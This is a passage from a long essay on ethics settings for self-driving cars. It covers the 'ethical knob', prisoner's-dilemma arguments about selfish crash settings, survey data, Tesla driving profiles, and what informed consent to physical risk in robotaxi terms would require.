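The philosopher Jason Millar made an early case for personal settings. In his example, a child trips and falls in the road just outside a narrow tunnel. A self-driving car carrying a man named Steve can't stop in time, so it must either hit the child or swerve into the wall and kill Steve. Millar calls the car a "moral proxy" because it acts on behalf of whoever chose its setting. If the manufacturer set it to protect Steve, but Steve believes he should risk his life for a child, the manufacturer has overridden his conscience. Millar considers it paternalistic for the manufacturer to make this choice for Steve, even if it picks what he would have picked. *The Ethical Knob* (Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, 2017) quotes his conclusion that designers should try to build in options "allowing the choice to be left to the user".

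Millar thinks Steve should decide because Steve's life is at risk and the manufacturer's isn't. This is a good reason to let Steve sacrifice himself, but a much weaker reason to let him sacrifice the child, whose life is also at risk. The argument is therefore stronger for a setting that lets passengers accept more danger themselves than for one that lets them shift danger to others.

*Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (Takaguchi, Kappes and colleagues, 2022) suggests two other arguments for letting users choose. One is that people should take moral responsibility for what they do with AI, and a person who has picked a setting can't easily blame the manufacturer for it. The other is that several answers to a dilemma are ethically plausible, especially when similar numbers of people are in danger on each side, so the state might let people follow their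 own values within limits. Liberal societies handle religious disagreement in roughly this way, although worship rarely endangers others and a crash setting always affects someone else, who may hold different values.

### How the ethical knob works

Contissa and colleagues, legal scholars in Bologna, designed a control called the ethical knob. In its simple form it has three positions. In altruistic mode, the AV always sacrifices its passengers to save other people. In egoistic mode, it always saves its passengers. In impartial mode, it minimises the number of deaths and uses a default or a random choice when the numbers are equal. A user could turn the knob before a trip, for instance because a child is on board. If the passengers are in no danger, the AV minimises deaths in every mode.

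A real AV has to deal in probabilities, so the more advanced knob turns smoothly from 0 to 1. Its position, x, is the weight on the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight on the life of someone outside. If swerving endangers the passenger and staying on course endangers a pedestrian, the AV compares

cost of swerving = x × probability that the passenger dies

cost of staying on course = (1 − x) × probability that the pedestrian dies

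and takes the cheaper option. The table uses figures from Contissa and colleagues.

| Weight on passenger | Risk to passenger if AV swerves | Risk to pedestrian if it doesn't | Cost of swerving | Cost of staying on course | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 90% | 0.30 | 0.36 | Swerves |
| 0.6 | 50% | 70% | 0.30 | 0.28 | Stays on course |
| 0.5 | 50% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.35 | Swerves |
| 0.95 | 10% | 100% | 0.095 | 0.05 | Stays on course |

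The knob sets how much the passenger's life counts relative to the pedestrian's. At 0.6, the passenger counts for 1.5 times as much, which is enough to change the result in the second row. At 0.95, the passenger counts for 19 times as much, and the AV kills the pedestrian to spare the passenger a 10% risk. Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law would accept this.

The same weights could also govern ordinary driving. On the invented narrow road, with one occupant, passing close has a weighted risk of x × 1 + (1 − x) × 6, and passing wide has a weighted risk of x × 5 + (1 − x) × 3. The two are equal when x is 3/7, or about 0.43, so the car would pass wide only if the passenger valued their own life at less than three quarters of the cyclist's. Someone who left the knob at the midpoint, thinking this was fair to everyone, would pass close every time, which few users would foresee from the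 word "impartial".

Some engineers have considered personal settings. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) describes software that distributes risk in all kinds of driving. Its developers acknowledge that countries, cultures and individuals may want different parameters, and they call user choice an important requirement. In *A genetic approach to the ethical knob* (2020), Iacca, Lagioia and colleagues propose that the AV learn its own knob position from simulated collisions, as a compromise between the passenger's preferences and social values. That would spare users a difficult choice, but someone would still have to decide which social values to include and how much weight to give each.

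### Who answers for the setting

Contissa and colleagues defend the knob mainly on legal grounds. A human driver who kills pedestrians to save their own life may escape punishment by pleading necessity. The defence varies between countries, but it generally requires a proportionate response to a present danger of serious injury that the person did not cause and could not otherwise avoid. A programmer, who is not in danger, would struggle to use it. Programming a car to kill several pedestrians instead of its one passenger would, in their view, be unjustifiable anywhere. If the passenger chooses instead, the person deciding is someone whose own life is in danger, so the defence may apply.

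This reasoning is doubtful because the passenger chooses in advance. Drivers can sometimes also rely on the distinction between killing and letting die, for example when they stay on course and hit several people instead of swerving into one. Contissa and colleagues deny that excuse to the knob's user because the user has had time to think. But time to think also weakens the plea of necessity. A driver with half a second to react deserves some leniency, but someone who set the knob to 0.95 at home the previous week may not deserve the same.

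Even if the defence succeeded, the user could still have to compensate the victims. Contissa and colleagues expect insurers to charge more for egoistic settings because they shift harm onto third parties. The manufacturer would have roughly the same duties as an ordinary carmaker, but would share liability if the knob allowed an illegal choice. Legislators or courts would therefore have to decide how selfish a setting may be.

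A limit on the knob would be a tradeoff rule for everyone, so the public would still have a decision to make even if users chose their own settings. A citizens' panel could debate whether the knob should stop at 0.5, 0.6 or 0.95. In Germany, the decree against putting occupants first would presumably rule out every setting above 0.5.

### Why self-protection could leave everyone worse off

The ethicists Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for a mandatory setting. They think personal settings would create a prisoner's dilemma, where each person does better by acting selfishly whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had cooperated.

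An invented example shows how this happens. Suppose everyone is equally often an AV occupant and a bystander. In a population of a million, ten times a year, an AV must kill either its one occupant or three bystanders. Each AV is set either to minimise deaths, which kills the occupant, or to protect its occupant, which kills the bystanders. The table shows one person's yearly risk of death, in chances per million.

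| | All other cars minimise deaths | All other cars protect occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Own car minimises deaths | 10 | 40 |
| Own car protects its occupant | 0 | 30 |

If all cars minimise deaths, ten occupants die per million people, so each person's risk is 10 in a million. If all cars protect their occupants, 30 bystanders die per million people, so each person's risk is 30 in a million. Someone whose car protects its occupants while all other cars minimise deaths faces no risk, because their own car won't sacrifice them and other cars won't hit them. Someone whose car minimises deaths while all other cars protect their occupants faces a risk of 40 in a million, 10 from their own car and 30 from the others.

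More generally, if a share s of the other cars protect their occupants, one person's risk is

30s + 10 if their own car minimises deaths

30s if their own car protects them

Choosing self-protection therefore always lowers a person's own risk by 10. It also adds a total of 30 to other people's risk, but this is spread over so many people that the chooser hardly feels it. If everyone chooses self-protection for this reason, each person's risk rises from 10 to 30.

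As the philosopher Tomislav Bracanović explains in *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gogoll and Müller expect even people who start with a moral setting to switch to a selfish one once they realise that selfish users are taking advantage of them. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state has to intervene, most simply through an industry standard requiring manufacturers to "Minimize the harm for all people affected!"

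A market without any knob could have the same problem. Bracanović quotes a hypothetical case from Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan in which two companies' cars both prevent 80 of every 100 deaths. The 20 remaining deaths are 10 passengers and 10 pedestrians with the first company's cars, and 2 passengers and 18 pedestrians with the second's. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan expect customers to flock to the second company. Banning the knob would therefore achieve little if manufacturers could still compete by shifting risk from their customers to other people.

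Higher insurance premiums could change the incentives. In the prisoner's dilemma example, suppose that insurers must pay £2 million for every bystander killed. A self-protecting car kills 30 bystanders per million person-years, so a fair surcharge is £60 a year. The setting reduces the owner's own risk of death by 10 in a million. If owners also value their own lives at £2 million, that reduction is worth only £20 to them, and they should leave the car on minimising. But if insurers pay only £500,000 per death, the surcharge falls to £15, and owners should choose self-protection again. The surcharge works only if damages are more than a third of the value that owners place on their own lives. It would be least effective with wealthy owners and with parents driving their children, who would pay a great deal for a small reduction in risk.

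### People who rarely walk and people who never ride

Gogoll and Müller argue that a mandatory setting is in everybody's interest. Their argument depends on people being occupants and bystanders in similar proportions. The next table changes how people travel in the invented example and leaves the rest the same.

| | All cars minimise deaths | All cars protect occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often occupant and bystander | 10 | 30 |
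| Never rides in a car | 0 | 30 |
| Rides as much as average, but is a bystander a tenth as often | 10 | 3 |

People who rarely walk are safer when every car protects its occupants. They face no prisoner's dilemma, because they would choose the selfish outcome for the whole town. Anyone who rides an average amount but is a bystander less than a third as often as average loses from the mandatory setting.

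The mandatory setting still prevents 20 deaths per million people, so the case for imposing it is strong. The state would just have to tell some drivers that they must accept more risk for other people's sake, instead of assuring them that they will benefit. Many of these drivers may have a child who walks to school or a parent who no longer drives, and would judge the setting differently if they considered the whole family.

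People who never ride do best under the mandatory setting and have the most to fear from personal ones, because other people's choices could raise their risk from 0 to 30. A proposal that defends personal settings in the name of autonomy gives these people no control over that risk, since they have no setting to choose.

Gogoll and Müller's problem arises only when the occupants are outnumbered, as when three bystanders and one occupant are in danger. If two occupants and one bystander are in danger, minimising deaths already protects the occupants, so a selfish setting gains them nothing.

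### The case for no settings at all

Bracanović rejects both kinds of setting. He thinks AVs should have no programmed rules that enable them to choose one human life over another.

His objections to personal settings assume that most users would choose selfishly. Kantians would object that a selfish setting uses other people merely as means. A customer uses a delivery driver as a means to get a pizza, but the driver agrees to this and gets paid. Nobody can presume that the driver also agrees to let the customer's AV run him over to avoid hitting a truck. Utilitarians would object that the setting favours some people's lives over others' and increases the number of deaths.

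Bracanović then uses the same two theories to argue against a mandatory setting. He argues that it takes a life-and-death moral decision away from individuals and gives it to the state, and that it still uses some people as means to save others. He doesn't think a democratic vote would solve these problems, because a majority can be wrong about ethics.

Bracanović's utilitarian objection is more surprising, since a mandatory setting would save the most lives. He compares such a setting to a well-known case in which killing a healthy man who has come to a hospital for tests would save five patients who each need a different organ. Most utilitarians reject killing him, partly because it would make people terrified of hospitals. Bracanović argues that a mandatory setting would similarly frighten people, since anyone crossing a street could be killed if their death would save more lives. This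 risk would affect far more people than the one in the hospital case, because nearly everyone uses the roads.

Bracanović argues that a crash rule could make people anxious even if it lowers everyone's risk, since killing hospital visitors for their organs could also improve average survival and would still terrify people. This is a fair point, but it leaves open whether people would see a crash rule as similar to the hospital case. He acknowledges that his comparison is conceptual and doesn't settle the psychological question. People already accept a large random risk of death in traffic, often without thinking about it.

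Bracanović accepts that having no settings would lead to more deaths than a mandatory setting, but fewer than selfish personal settings. In the invented example, suppose an AV without a setting brakes in its lane, killing the occupant in half of the dilemmas and the three bystanders in the other half. That would cause 5 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 20 deaths per million people, compared with 10 under the mandatory setting. He thinks the moral damage settings cause is serious enough to justify such a difference, though someone who puts more weight on the ten extra deaths will disagree.

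A bigger difficulty is that braking in the lane is also a policy. If engineers discover that it spares the occupant nine times out of ten, keeping it has nearly the same effect as choosing to protect the occupant, and calling it "no setting" makes that choice harder to see. In ordinary driving, an AV can't avoid having a setting. When it overtakes a cyclist, it must leave some amount of room, and no amount is neutral between the cyclist and the occupants. Bracanović's proposal makes the most sense as a ban on special rules for choosing victims in a dilemma, which is close to what the European experts proposed. Someone would still have to set the weights for everyday driving.

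### What people choose when they can

The harm personal settings would do depends on how many people would use them to protect themselves. Takaguchi and colleagues asked about this in online surveys of 186 people in the UK and 346 in Japan in 2021 and early 2022. Participants could choose a car that always saved its occupants, always saved pedestrians, saved the greater number, or picked at random. The researchers then asked them to imagine a young family member who would often be in the car or often be a pedestrian.

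| Setting chosen for own car | UK | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Save the most people | 45.7% | 24.6% |
| Save pedestrians | 23.4% | 56.9% |
| Save occupants | 23.4% | 15.6% |
| Save occupants, if a young relative often rides | 57% | 40.2% |
| Save pedestrians, if a young relative often walks | 50% | 74.3% |

Without the family prompt, only a minority wanted a car that always protected them. Other experiments found similar preferences when many lives were at stake. In four experiments in *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021), participants programmed their own AV to save either the driver or five pedestrians. Most chose the pedestrians, although the perceived risk of injury to each side influenced their choice. People seem less willing to sacrifice themselves when the numbers are equal. Bracanović cites a poll in which 64% said they would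 sacrifice a child to save themselves. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* also reports self-protective judgments, even when the numbers clearly favoured one option, but participants were more willing to save the larger group as it grew.

The British answers can be applied to the prisoner's dilemma example, where annual deaths per million people are 10 + 20s and s is the share of cars that protect their occupants. If that share is 23.4%, about 15 people per million die each year. If it is 57%, the figure when people imagine a child in the back seat, about 21 die. Both results are well below the 30 deaths that would occur if every car protected its occupants, so Gogoll and Müller's worst case requires more selfishness than these surveys found. But nobody in the surveys had lived for years among self-protecting cars, which is when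 Gogoll and Müller expect people to switch to them. People may also describe themselves as more altruistic than they would be when buying a car.

Takaguchi and colleagues use their results to argue for personal settings, which they say would save lives. They told participants that AVs would reduce accidents by 90 to 94%. If so, getting people out of human-driven cars matters more than what AVs do in a rare dilemma. Before hearing about any setting, 74% of the British participants and 82% of the Japanese said they were likely to buy an AV. Willingness fell in both countries when the researchers named any single setting for every car. For instance, it fell to 47% among the British if all AVs saved their occupants, and to 60% among the Japanese if all AVs saved pedestrians.

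An invented calculation shows how this could outweigh the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that human-driven cars cause 100 deaths per million people, AVs with a mandatory setting cause 10, and AVs with personal settings cause 20. If half the population buys AVs under the mandatory rule and three quarters buy them when free to choose, then

mandatory setting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55 deaths

personal settings: 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 100 = 40 deaths

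Once everyone uses AVs, the order reverses, and the mandatory setting leads to 10 deaths instead of 20. To get both benefits, Takaguchi and colleagues suggest allowing personal settings at first and requiring a single one after AVs have largely replaced other cars. A government that tried this would have to take away protection that owners had paid for.

The survey supports the first step less directly than it seems to. The researchers never asked how likely people were to buy an AV if they could choose its setting. Their 74% and 82% come from a question that mentioned no setting, and some of the later fall may have come from reminding people that the car might kill someone. The answers about mandatory settings give a better estimate. 23.1% of the British respondents and 21.1% of the Japanese would refuse to buy under all three. The other 77% and 79% would accept at least one setting, so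 they might buy if they could select it. These shares are close to the original figures, which makes the researchers' conclusion plausible. It still rests on stated intentions from fairly small convenience samples, and robotaxi passengers don't buy the car.

In a further task, participants made 36 choices between cars with different settings and prices. The average British participant disliked switching from a car that saved the most people to one that saved pedestrians as much as a £10,700 price increase. The average Japanese participant liked the same switch as much as a £4,180 price cut. The British figure may be unreliable because prices ranged only from £15,000 to £23,000, so no choice involved a difference that large. But the two countries clearly had opposite preferences on average, so a single worldwide setting would disappoint many people somewhere.

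### Whether selfishness spreads

Gogoll and Müller predict that selfish settings will drive out moral ones. Experiments on other kinds of cooperation give some reason to doubt this. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (2021) describes earlier work in which de Melo and others found that people cooperated more in a social dilemma when they programmed an agent in advance than when they acted for themselves. Programming seemed to make people think about long-term consequences and rely on social norms. An ethics setting also makes people decide in advance, so it might have a similar effect.

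*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which groups faced a shared loss if their members contributed too little. Cooperation and group success increased when participants let an artificial agent play for them, but the benefit was smaller in groups that mixed humans and agents. Participants also underestimated how much the agents would contribute. If AV owners similarly believe that most other cars are set selfishly, they may set their own to protect themselves, even if the belief is false. Publishing the actual share of each setting could correct the belief, but it would backfire if selfish settings turned out to be common.

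Traffic simulations are closer to the subject but involve ordinary manoeuvres. In *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a simulated human driver tried to merge into a stream of AVs. The merge mostly failed when the AVs were purely egoistic, and AVs that gave some weight to others reduced crashes. The researchers chose how selfish the AVs were, so the results show the harm selfishness does but not how common it would be. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) let behaviour change over time. Cooperation generally increased, even though some lane changes were social dilemmas, and sharing information through social contacts helped it spread. But the AVs' cooperation stayed about the same when they made up only a fifth of the traffic and had no such contacts.

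Drivers who change lanes meet each other constantly and can see who gives way, but they would almost never see each other's crash settings in action. Even in the invented example, which makes dilemmas far more common than they probably are, most people would never experience one. They would learn about other people's settings from news reports and advertising, and a single widely shared video of an AV sacrificing its passenger could change more settings than years of uneventful driving. None of these experiments tested the effect of such exposure.

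### Driving profiles already on sale

The closest thing to a personal ethics setting on sale today is a driving profile, which changes how a driver-assistance system drives. Many cars with adaptive cruise control have a simple version that lets the driver choose the gap to the car ahead. Tesla offers a wider choice in its supervised self-driving software, which steers, brakes and changes lanes but requires a human to watch the road.

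In 2021, Tesla gave drivers using a test version of its driving software three profiles, called Chill, Average and Assertive. Tesla said that in Assertive, the car would follow other vehicles more closely, change lanes more often and might make "rolling stops", passing stop signs slowly without halting. After discussions with the US federal road safety agency, Tesla recalled nearly 54,000 cars in early 2022 and disabled rolling stops with a software update.

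In October 2025, Tesla introduced a profile for its Full Self-Driving software called Mad Max, which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the existing Hurry profile. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration contacted Tesla for more information and said the human driver was responsible for obeying traffic laws. Earlier that month, the agency had opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles into traffic violations by Teslas using the software.

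The agency's answer about responsibility would not work for an AV, which has no human driver to supervise it. The UN rules and the British draft principles require AVs to follow traffic law, so a profile that broke the speed limit would be unacceptable even if the user had asked for it. They give less guidance on a profile that stays within the law but follows other cars more closely. The French committee's proposal to certify each driving mode would at least require someone to examine such a profile.

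A Tesla driver who picks a profile chooses a style of driving, sees the result within minutes, and can brake or switch to another profile. The user of an ethical knob chooses how the car weighs human lives in a crash. That choice may never matter, and if it does, the user can't intervene.

Self-interest also gives drivers some reason to avoid an aggressive profile, which usually shortens the trip but puts them in more danger along with everyone else. But self-interest only encourages an egoistic crash setting, which makes the user safer by endangering other people. Profiles could still cause more injuries in total than crash settings, because they affect every minute of driving. When a driver chooses a shorter following distance, a family in the car ahead bears part of the risk and cannot know which profile that driver selected.

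## What would consent beyond "take it or leave it" require?

A driver who selects a profile or clicks "I agree" has given some kind of permission, but that action shows little about what the driver understood or could have refused. Bonnefon and colleagues called for going beyond "take-it-or-leave-it" consent, in which people must accept all the terms to use a service, but they were discussing data and service agreements. Some of their ideas also suit physical risk, but others fit it badly.

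### What the European experts asked for

AVs collect a lot of data about their passengers, and companies can use it to infer someone's finances, ethnicity or political views. Recommendation 7 separates the data a vehicle needs from other data. A robotaxi operator needs to know where a rider is waiting. If it also wants to share her travel history with advertisers, it must get her explicit, free and informed consent. It should tell her what refusing would mean, and it may not deny her the ride for refusing.

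Recommendation 8 calls for "agile and continuous" consent, which lets people agree to some uses of their data and not others, and change their minds later. Because hardly anyone wants to answer a separate question about every use, the experts suggest software that lets a person choose a general strategy, such as sharing only what the ride requires, and then applies it to each request. Auditors or certifiers would check that the software worked properly.

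The experts didn't expect better consent forms to be enough. They wanted competition law to prevent monopolies, for example through rules against having only one provider in an area. They also wanted industry standards that protect people whatever they have agreed to, including limits on what a company may infer about its riders.

Some of this now exists. Waymo (2026) says in its August privacy policy that it films inside its cars during trips but records sound there only during support calls or when riders turn the microphones on. It also recognises the Global Privacy Control, a browser setting that sends every website the same refusal to have data sold or shared, much like the experts' strategy tool. But in Europe, Waymo uses camera recordings to map roads and test its vehicles on the basis of its "legitimate interests", a legal ground that doesn't require consent. Malta's data protection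 authority (IDPC) warns in its guidance, *Conditions for Valid Consent*, against treating consent as the best or default ground.

The experts based Recommendation 8 partly on Article 7 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. Under this article, a company that relies on consent must be able to show that the person consented, and must keep the request distinct from other matters in the same document. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service conditional on consent to data use that the service didn't need.

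Recital 43, an explanatory passage reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, goes further and presumes that such consent was not free. The same presumption applies when a company demands a single consent for several uses of personal data that it should have asked about separately. Bonnefon and colleagues describe Article 7 as a ban on forced consent. Their description is slightly stronger than the article's wording, but a company that forced consent in this way would have a weak defence.

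### From personal data to physical risk

The rule against denying service depends on the difference between necessary and unnecessary data. An AV doesn't need to share anyone's travel history to drive, but it does have to divide risk somehow, so a rider can't reject every tradeoff rule and still expect a ride.

A rider could still reject a particular rule. If a regulator has approved both close and wide passing, the vehicle can work with either, so a company that required riders to accept close passing would be demanding something the service doesn't need. The nearest equivalent to Recommendation 7 would give anyone who refuses an optional setting the standard one at the same price.

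The experts' reasons for protecting riders' data apply at least as strongly to their physical safety. They worried that mobility companies would exploit riders who had little power to negotiate, and an injury is usually worse than an unwanted advertisement. Their principle of autonomy may also support giving riders a say over safety. Filippo Santoni de Sio, the expert group's rapporteur, later examined that principle with Fabio Fossa in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy* (2023). They find that one meaning of autonomy is control over driving decisions. Respecting it would mean giving users some control over any vehicle operations that affect their "moral sphere". Operations that affect how much danger a user's car poses to a cyclist would seem to qualify.

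Santoni de Sio and Fossa also identify a conflict between direct control over driving, which requires a driver, and full automation, which most benefits people who can't drive. Choosing a setting before the trip partly avoids this conflict, since a blind passenger could do it. Whether or not companies should offer such settings, a company that asks people to accept a risk should meet at least the standard of consent that applies to their data.

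### What figures to show

Robotaxi riders currently agree to risks without seeing any figures. In a section of its October 2023 terms of service, Waymo (2023) warns that its driving system "may function erratically or improperly", and riders acknowledge that they understand the risks described there. The section mainly says that the car might not reach the destination or that the rider might suffer inconvenience or discomfort, and it doesn't mention injury. Uber's *U.S. Terms of Use* contain almost the same warning about AVs booked through its app.

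Motional's *Liability Waiver for Rides*, for robotaxi trips booked through Uber, is more candid and mentions collisions, serious injury and death. It lists weather, road conditions, other motorists, and the passenger's "own actions or inaction" as possible causes, but not the driving software. None of the three companies explains in these documents how the vehicle divides risk between its passengers and other people.

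To consent to a risk setting, people would need to know how it affects their own risk and everyone else's. Figures for a single manoeuvre would not help much, because 1 in a million and 5 in a million both seem negligible. The next table converts the figures from the invented narrow-road example into yearly totals for 100,000 owners, assuming each owner's car passes 20 cyclists a year on such roads.

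| Setting | Occupants seriously injured per year | Cyclists seriously injured per year |
|---|---|---|
| Close pass | 2 | 12 |
| Wide pass | 10 | 6 |

An owner who saw only the occupants' column would learn that the wide pass is five times as dangerous for occupants. Adding the cyclists' column would show that it injures eight more occupants but six fewer cyclists. The company should also include figures for ordinary cars, because even the wide pass might be safer for occupants than human driving. Since many of these numbers would have to come from simulation, the company should give ranges and explain how it got them.

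The name of a setting should describe what the car does. An owner can check on the road whether the car "leaves at least 1.5 metres", but not whether it is "impartial".

Someone independent should also check the company's figures. Under Recommendation 12, public authorities would set up bodies to audit AV algorithms, with consumer or user representatives as members. These bodies could test whether the software divides risk as advertised. The US road safety agency, NHTSA, already examines part of what a vehicle communicates. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), says the agency's investigation covers whether Full Self-Driving adequately indicates its intended manoeuvres to the driver.

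### Whether people take it in

Many people won't read even excellent figures. The transport lawyer Gregory Rodriguez made this point about terms of use in *Do We Need to Upgrade from "Informed Consent" to "Informed Risk"*, a 2018 Eno Center for Transportation op-ed. Uber's terms then filled 12 pages, and people had little reason to study terms they couldn't negotiate. He proposed that companies begin with a short statement of the risks, the data they collect and the rights users give up, much as drug advertisements list side effects. This would make the terms quicker to read, but users still couldn't negotiate them.

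*Legal issues in automated vehicles* (Pattinson, Chen and Basu, 2020) reviews evidence that people often skim or ignore online terms to reach a service sooner. They don't necessarily absorb safety information any better. During an emergency on a Southwest Airlines flight in 2018, many passengers couldn't quickly find their oxygen masks or use them properly, despite a safety demonstration on that flight. A person already sitting in an AV has decided to travel, and designers usually try to make the next step as effortless as possible, so it is easy to agree without thinking.

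It isn't certain that people behave this way in cars. Pattinson and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had properly studied whether drivers ignore on-screen warnings, and suggested that mentioning licence penalties or criminal charges might get their attention.

Drivers care about settings whose effects they can feel. According to IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese news report, many Tesla owners objected when the company removed their control over Full Self-Driving's maximum speed. Some said they often had to take over because the car drove at the wrong speed. By contrast, someone who misunderstood a crash setting might never find out.

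Pattinson and colleagues focused mainly on using a driver's consent to divide legal responsibility between driver and vehicle. They considered vehicles that drive themselves for part of a journey and then hand control back. Before setting off, the driver would use a screen to accept responsibility for any accident after taking over. Under the common-law principle of *volenti non fit injuria*, someone who willingly accepts a known risk can't later claim compensation for it.

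That defence works only if the driver understood the risk, and handovers are more dangerous than most people would guess. In the studies that Pattinson and colleagues cite, drivers could have their hands on the wheel within 1.5 seconds but needed 8 to 40 seconds to refocus on the road. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 250 metres in 8 seconds and 1,250 metres in 40. A driver who crashed before refocusing could argue that a few lines on a screen had not conveyed this danger. If a court agreed, the driver's click would no longer protect the manufacturer.

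Pattinson and colleagues recommend special driver training, preferably in real vehicles, and possibly a separate licence. Trained drivers would then have experienced a handover of control before agreeing to one. For a risk setting, a buyer could try both passing distances on a test drive and then answer a few questions, such as which setting is safer for cyclists. Someone who gets that question wrong hasn't given informed consent, even if they have signed an agreement. This process would be reasonable for someone buying a car, but absurd for a passenger who only wants a ride home.

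### A robotaxi late at night

Bonnefon and colleagues name four conditions that can leave a rider with little or no power to choose or negotiate: time pressure, off-hours travel, an unsafe area, and a lack of other transport. For example, a woman might finish work at one in the morning, after the last bus, on a street where she doesn't feel safe. A robotaxi is four minutes away, and she sees its terms for the first time when she installs the app.

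She would accept almost anything. Under Waymo's 2023 terms, she must agree to everything or not use the service, and that includes taking most disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. Cowan (2026), in *Get way more money on your Waymo cases*, an injury lawyer's guide, considers the arbitration clause in the March 2026 terms enforceable against account holders because Waymo presents it clearly and users must click to agree. Her click can therefore create a binding contract even though it is very poor evidence that she freely accepted a risk.

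Better information would not solve her problem, because if the app showed her the table of injuries and asked her to choose a passing distance, she would pick whatever made the car come sooner. So the app shouldn't ask, and the car should use a standard setting that a regulator can justify even to people who never agreed to it. This default matters more than any consent screen, because riders in a hurry will leave it as it is. The default shouldn't move risk from customers to people outside the car, or make the rider less safe than she would be in an ordinary taxi. The company could offer any optional settings at a calmer time, and refusing them should not affect her fare or how long she waits.

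Competition wouldn't help her much either. A second robotaxi company gives her an alternative only if its terms are different, and Waymo's and Uber's warnings are nearly identical. Even if the terms differed, she would sensibly compare waiting times first. Consumer law could do more for her. *Pre-formulated Declarations of Data Subject Consent* discusses a provision in the GDPR's recitals that pre-written declarations of consent should not contain unfair terms. Such a rule protects her even if she doesn't notice the unfair term.

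Waymo's 2023 terms give new users 30 days to opt out of arbitration by email, so the woman could reconsider at home. But she would have to know about this option, and it applies only to arbitration. A company could easily send riders a reminder the next morning and let them reconsider other optional terms too.

An owner configuring a car at home is in a much better position. He can study the figures, try each setting, talk to his family and change his mind later. But he may feel less free to refuse because, as Pattinson and colleagues point out, people who have already bought or hired a vehicle are inclined to accept whatever conditions allow them to use it. The dealer should therefore show him the settings before he pays. If the manufacturer reveals a condition only afterwards and he refuses it, he should be able to keep the standard setting or return the car for a refund.

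### When to ask again

Tesla's driving profiles show why consent given once may not last. Owners now choose among five, from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". IT之家 reports that the behaviour of each profile changes between software updates, sometimes considerably. Some owners complained that "Standard" drove too fast, while others found "Mad Max" driving below the speed limit. An owner who chose "Standard" in the spring could find the car driving noticeably differently by the summer under the same profile, and would still have to pay any speeding tickets.

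Robotaxi companies reserve similar freedom. Waymo's 2023 terms allow it to modify its service without notice. If it changes the terms, it notifies riders and treats their continued use as acceptance. Uber's changes to its terms take effect as soon as it posts them, and it tells users to check regularly. In its 2026 privacy policy, however, Waymo promises not to reduce people's rights under the policy without their explicit consent.

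An AV company could make a similar promise about risk, but asking for consent after every update would backfire. Pattinson and colleagues describe "warning fatigue", which sets in when people face requests about their rights every day. It would be better to link each new request to the figures the owner originally accepted, for example 10 injured occupants and 6 injured cyclists in the table he saw when he chose the wide pass.

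| After the update | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| 9 occupants, 6 cyclists | Tell him, because nobody's risk has risen |
| 14 occupants, 4 cyclists | Ask him, because he accepted a smaller risk to himself |
| 8 occupants, 9 cyclists | Get the regulator's approval first, then ask him whether he still wants the setting |

A regulator would have to decide how large a change requires a new request for consent, since a company could otherwise call every change minor. If the owner doesn't answer, the car should still install the update, because it may also repair a dangerous fault, but use the standard setting until the owner responds.

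Regulators can also protect riders who never open the message. In January 2026, Waymo asked the California Public Utilities Commission to approve an updated Passenger Safety Plan because it was introducing a new vehicle model and expanding its territory (Waymo, *Advice Letter Summary Form*, 2026). The safety report that Britain's advisers wanted before any shift in risk between road users would work similarly.

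People's preferences can change even when the software doesn't. Fossa (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy*, discusses letting passengers set their own criteria for route planning. A passenger might tell the car to avoid a neighbourhood she considers unsafe, but want to go straight through it on the way to a hospital. A preference saved months earlier would then work against her. Any tool that applies a fixed strategy has this problem, which is a good reason to let people override their choices easily.

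A passenger should be able to return to the standard risk setting with one tap. Switching to an optional setting should require looking at the figures again, because a passenger who is late or frightened is in a poor position to consider other people's safety.

Withdrawing consent also has physical limits. A rider in a Waymo car can press a button to make it pull over and let them out early. The woman going home at night could press it, but she would be back on the street. Withdrawing consent to a crash setting works only if the user does it well before a crash.

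### What no user agreement can cover

A well-informed adult can accept the ordinary risks of a journey and optional uses of their own data. They can probably also accept some extra danger to protect other people, as an owner does by choosing the wide pass. But their agreement can't excuse everything the company does, even when only their own safety is at stake. Pattinson and colleagues note that a manufacturer can't use a driver's consent to escape liability for a defective vehicle.

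Companies' terms differ on liability for negligence. Waymo's 2023 terms limit most claims to the price of the ride, but not claims for injuries caused by Waymo's negligence or by a defect. Motional has a similar limit, with exceptions for gross negligence and design defects but not for ordinary negligence. If Motional's ordinary negligence injured a passenger on a $20 trip, the company could try to pay no more than $20 wherever the law allowed it. Few riders would discover this difference before getting in, which is a good reason for the law to set a minimum level of liability.

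One person's agreement also can't reliably bind the others in the car. Waymo's terms apply to guests and make the account holder responsible for ensuring that they agree. Cowan thinks that whether a court would enforce the arbitration clause against a guest would depend on facts such as whether the guest had a chance to read the terms or was a minor. A risk setting would raise the same problem, because an owner who accepts more danger to protect cyclists also accepts it for any passengers. The car should at least notify passengers when it isn't using the standard setting.

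People outside the car have usually agreed to nothing. Cowan writes that pedestrians and cyclists without a Waymo account aren't bound by the company's terms and can go to court. But if a Waymo hit the woman from the late shift, who does have an account, while she was cycling a year later, the company could argue that she had agreed to arbitration when she accepted its terms to get a ride home.

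## Can people outside the vehicle consent to the risk?

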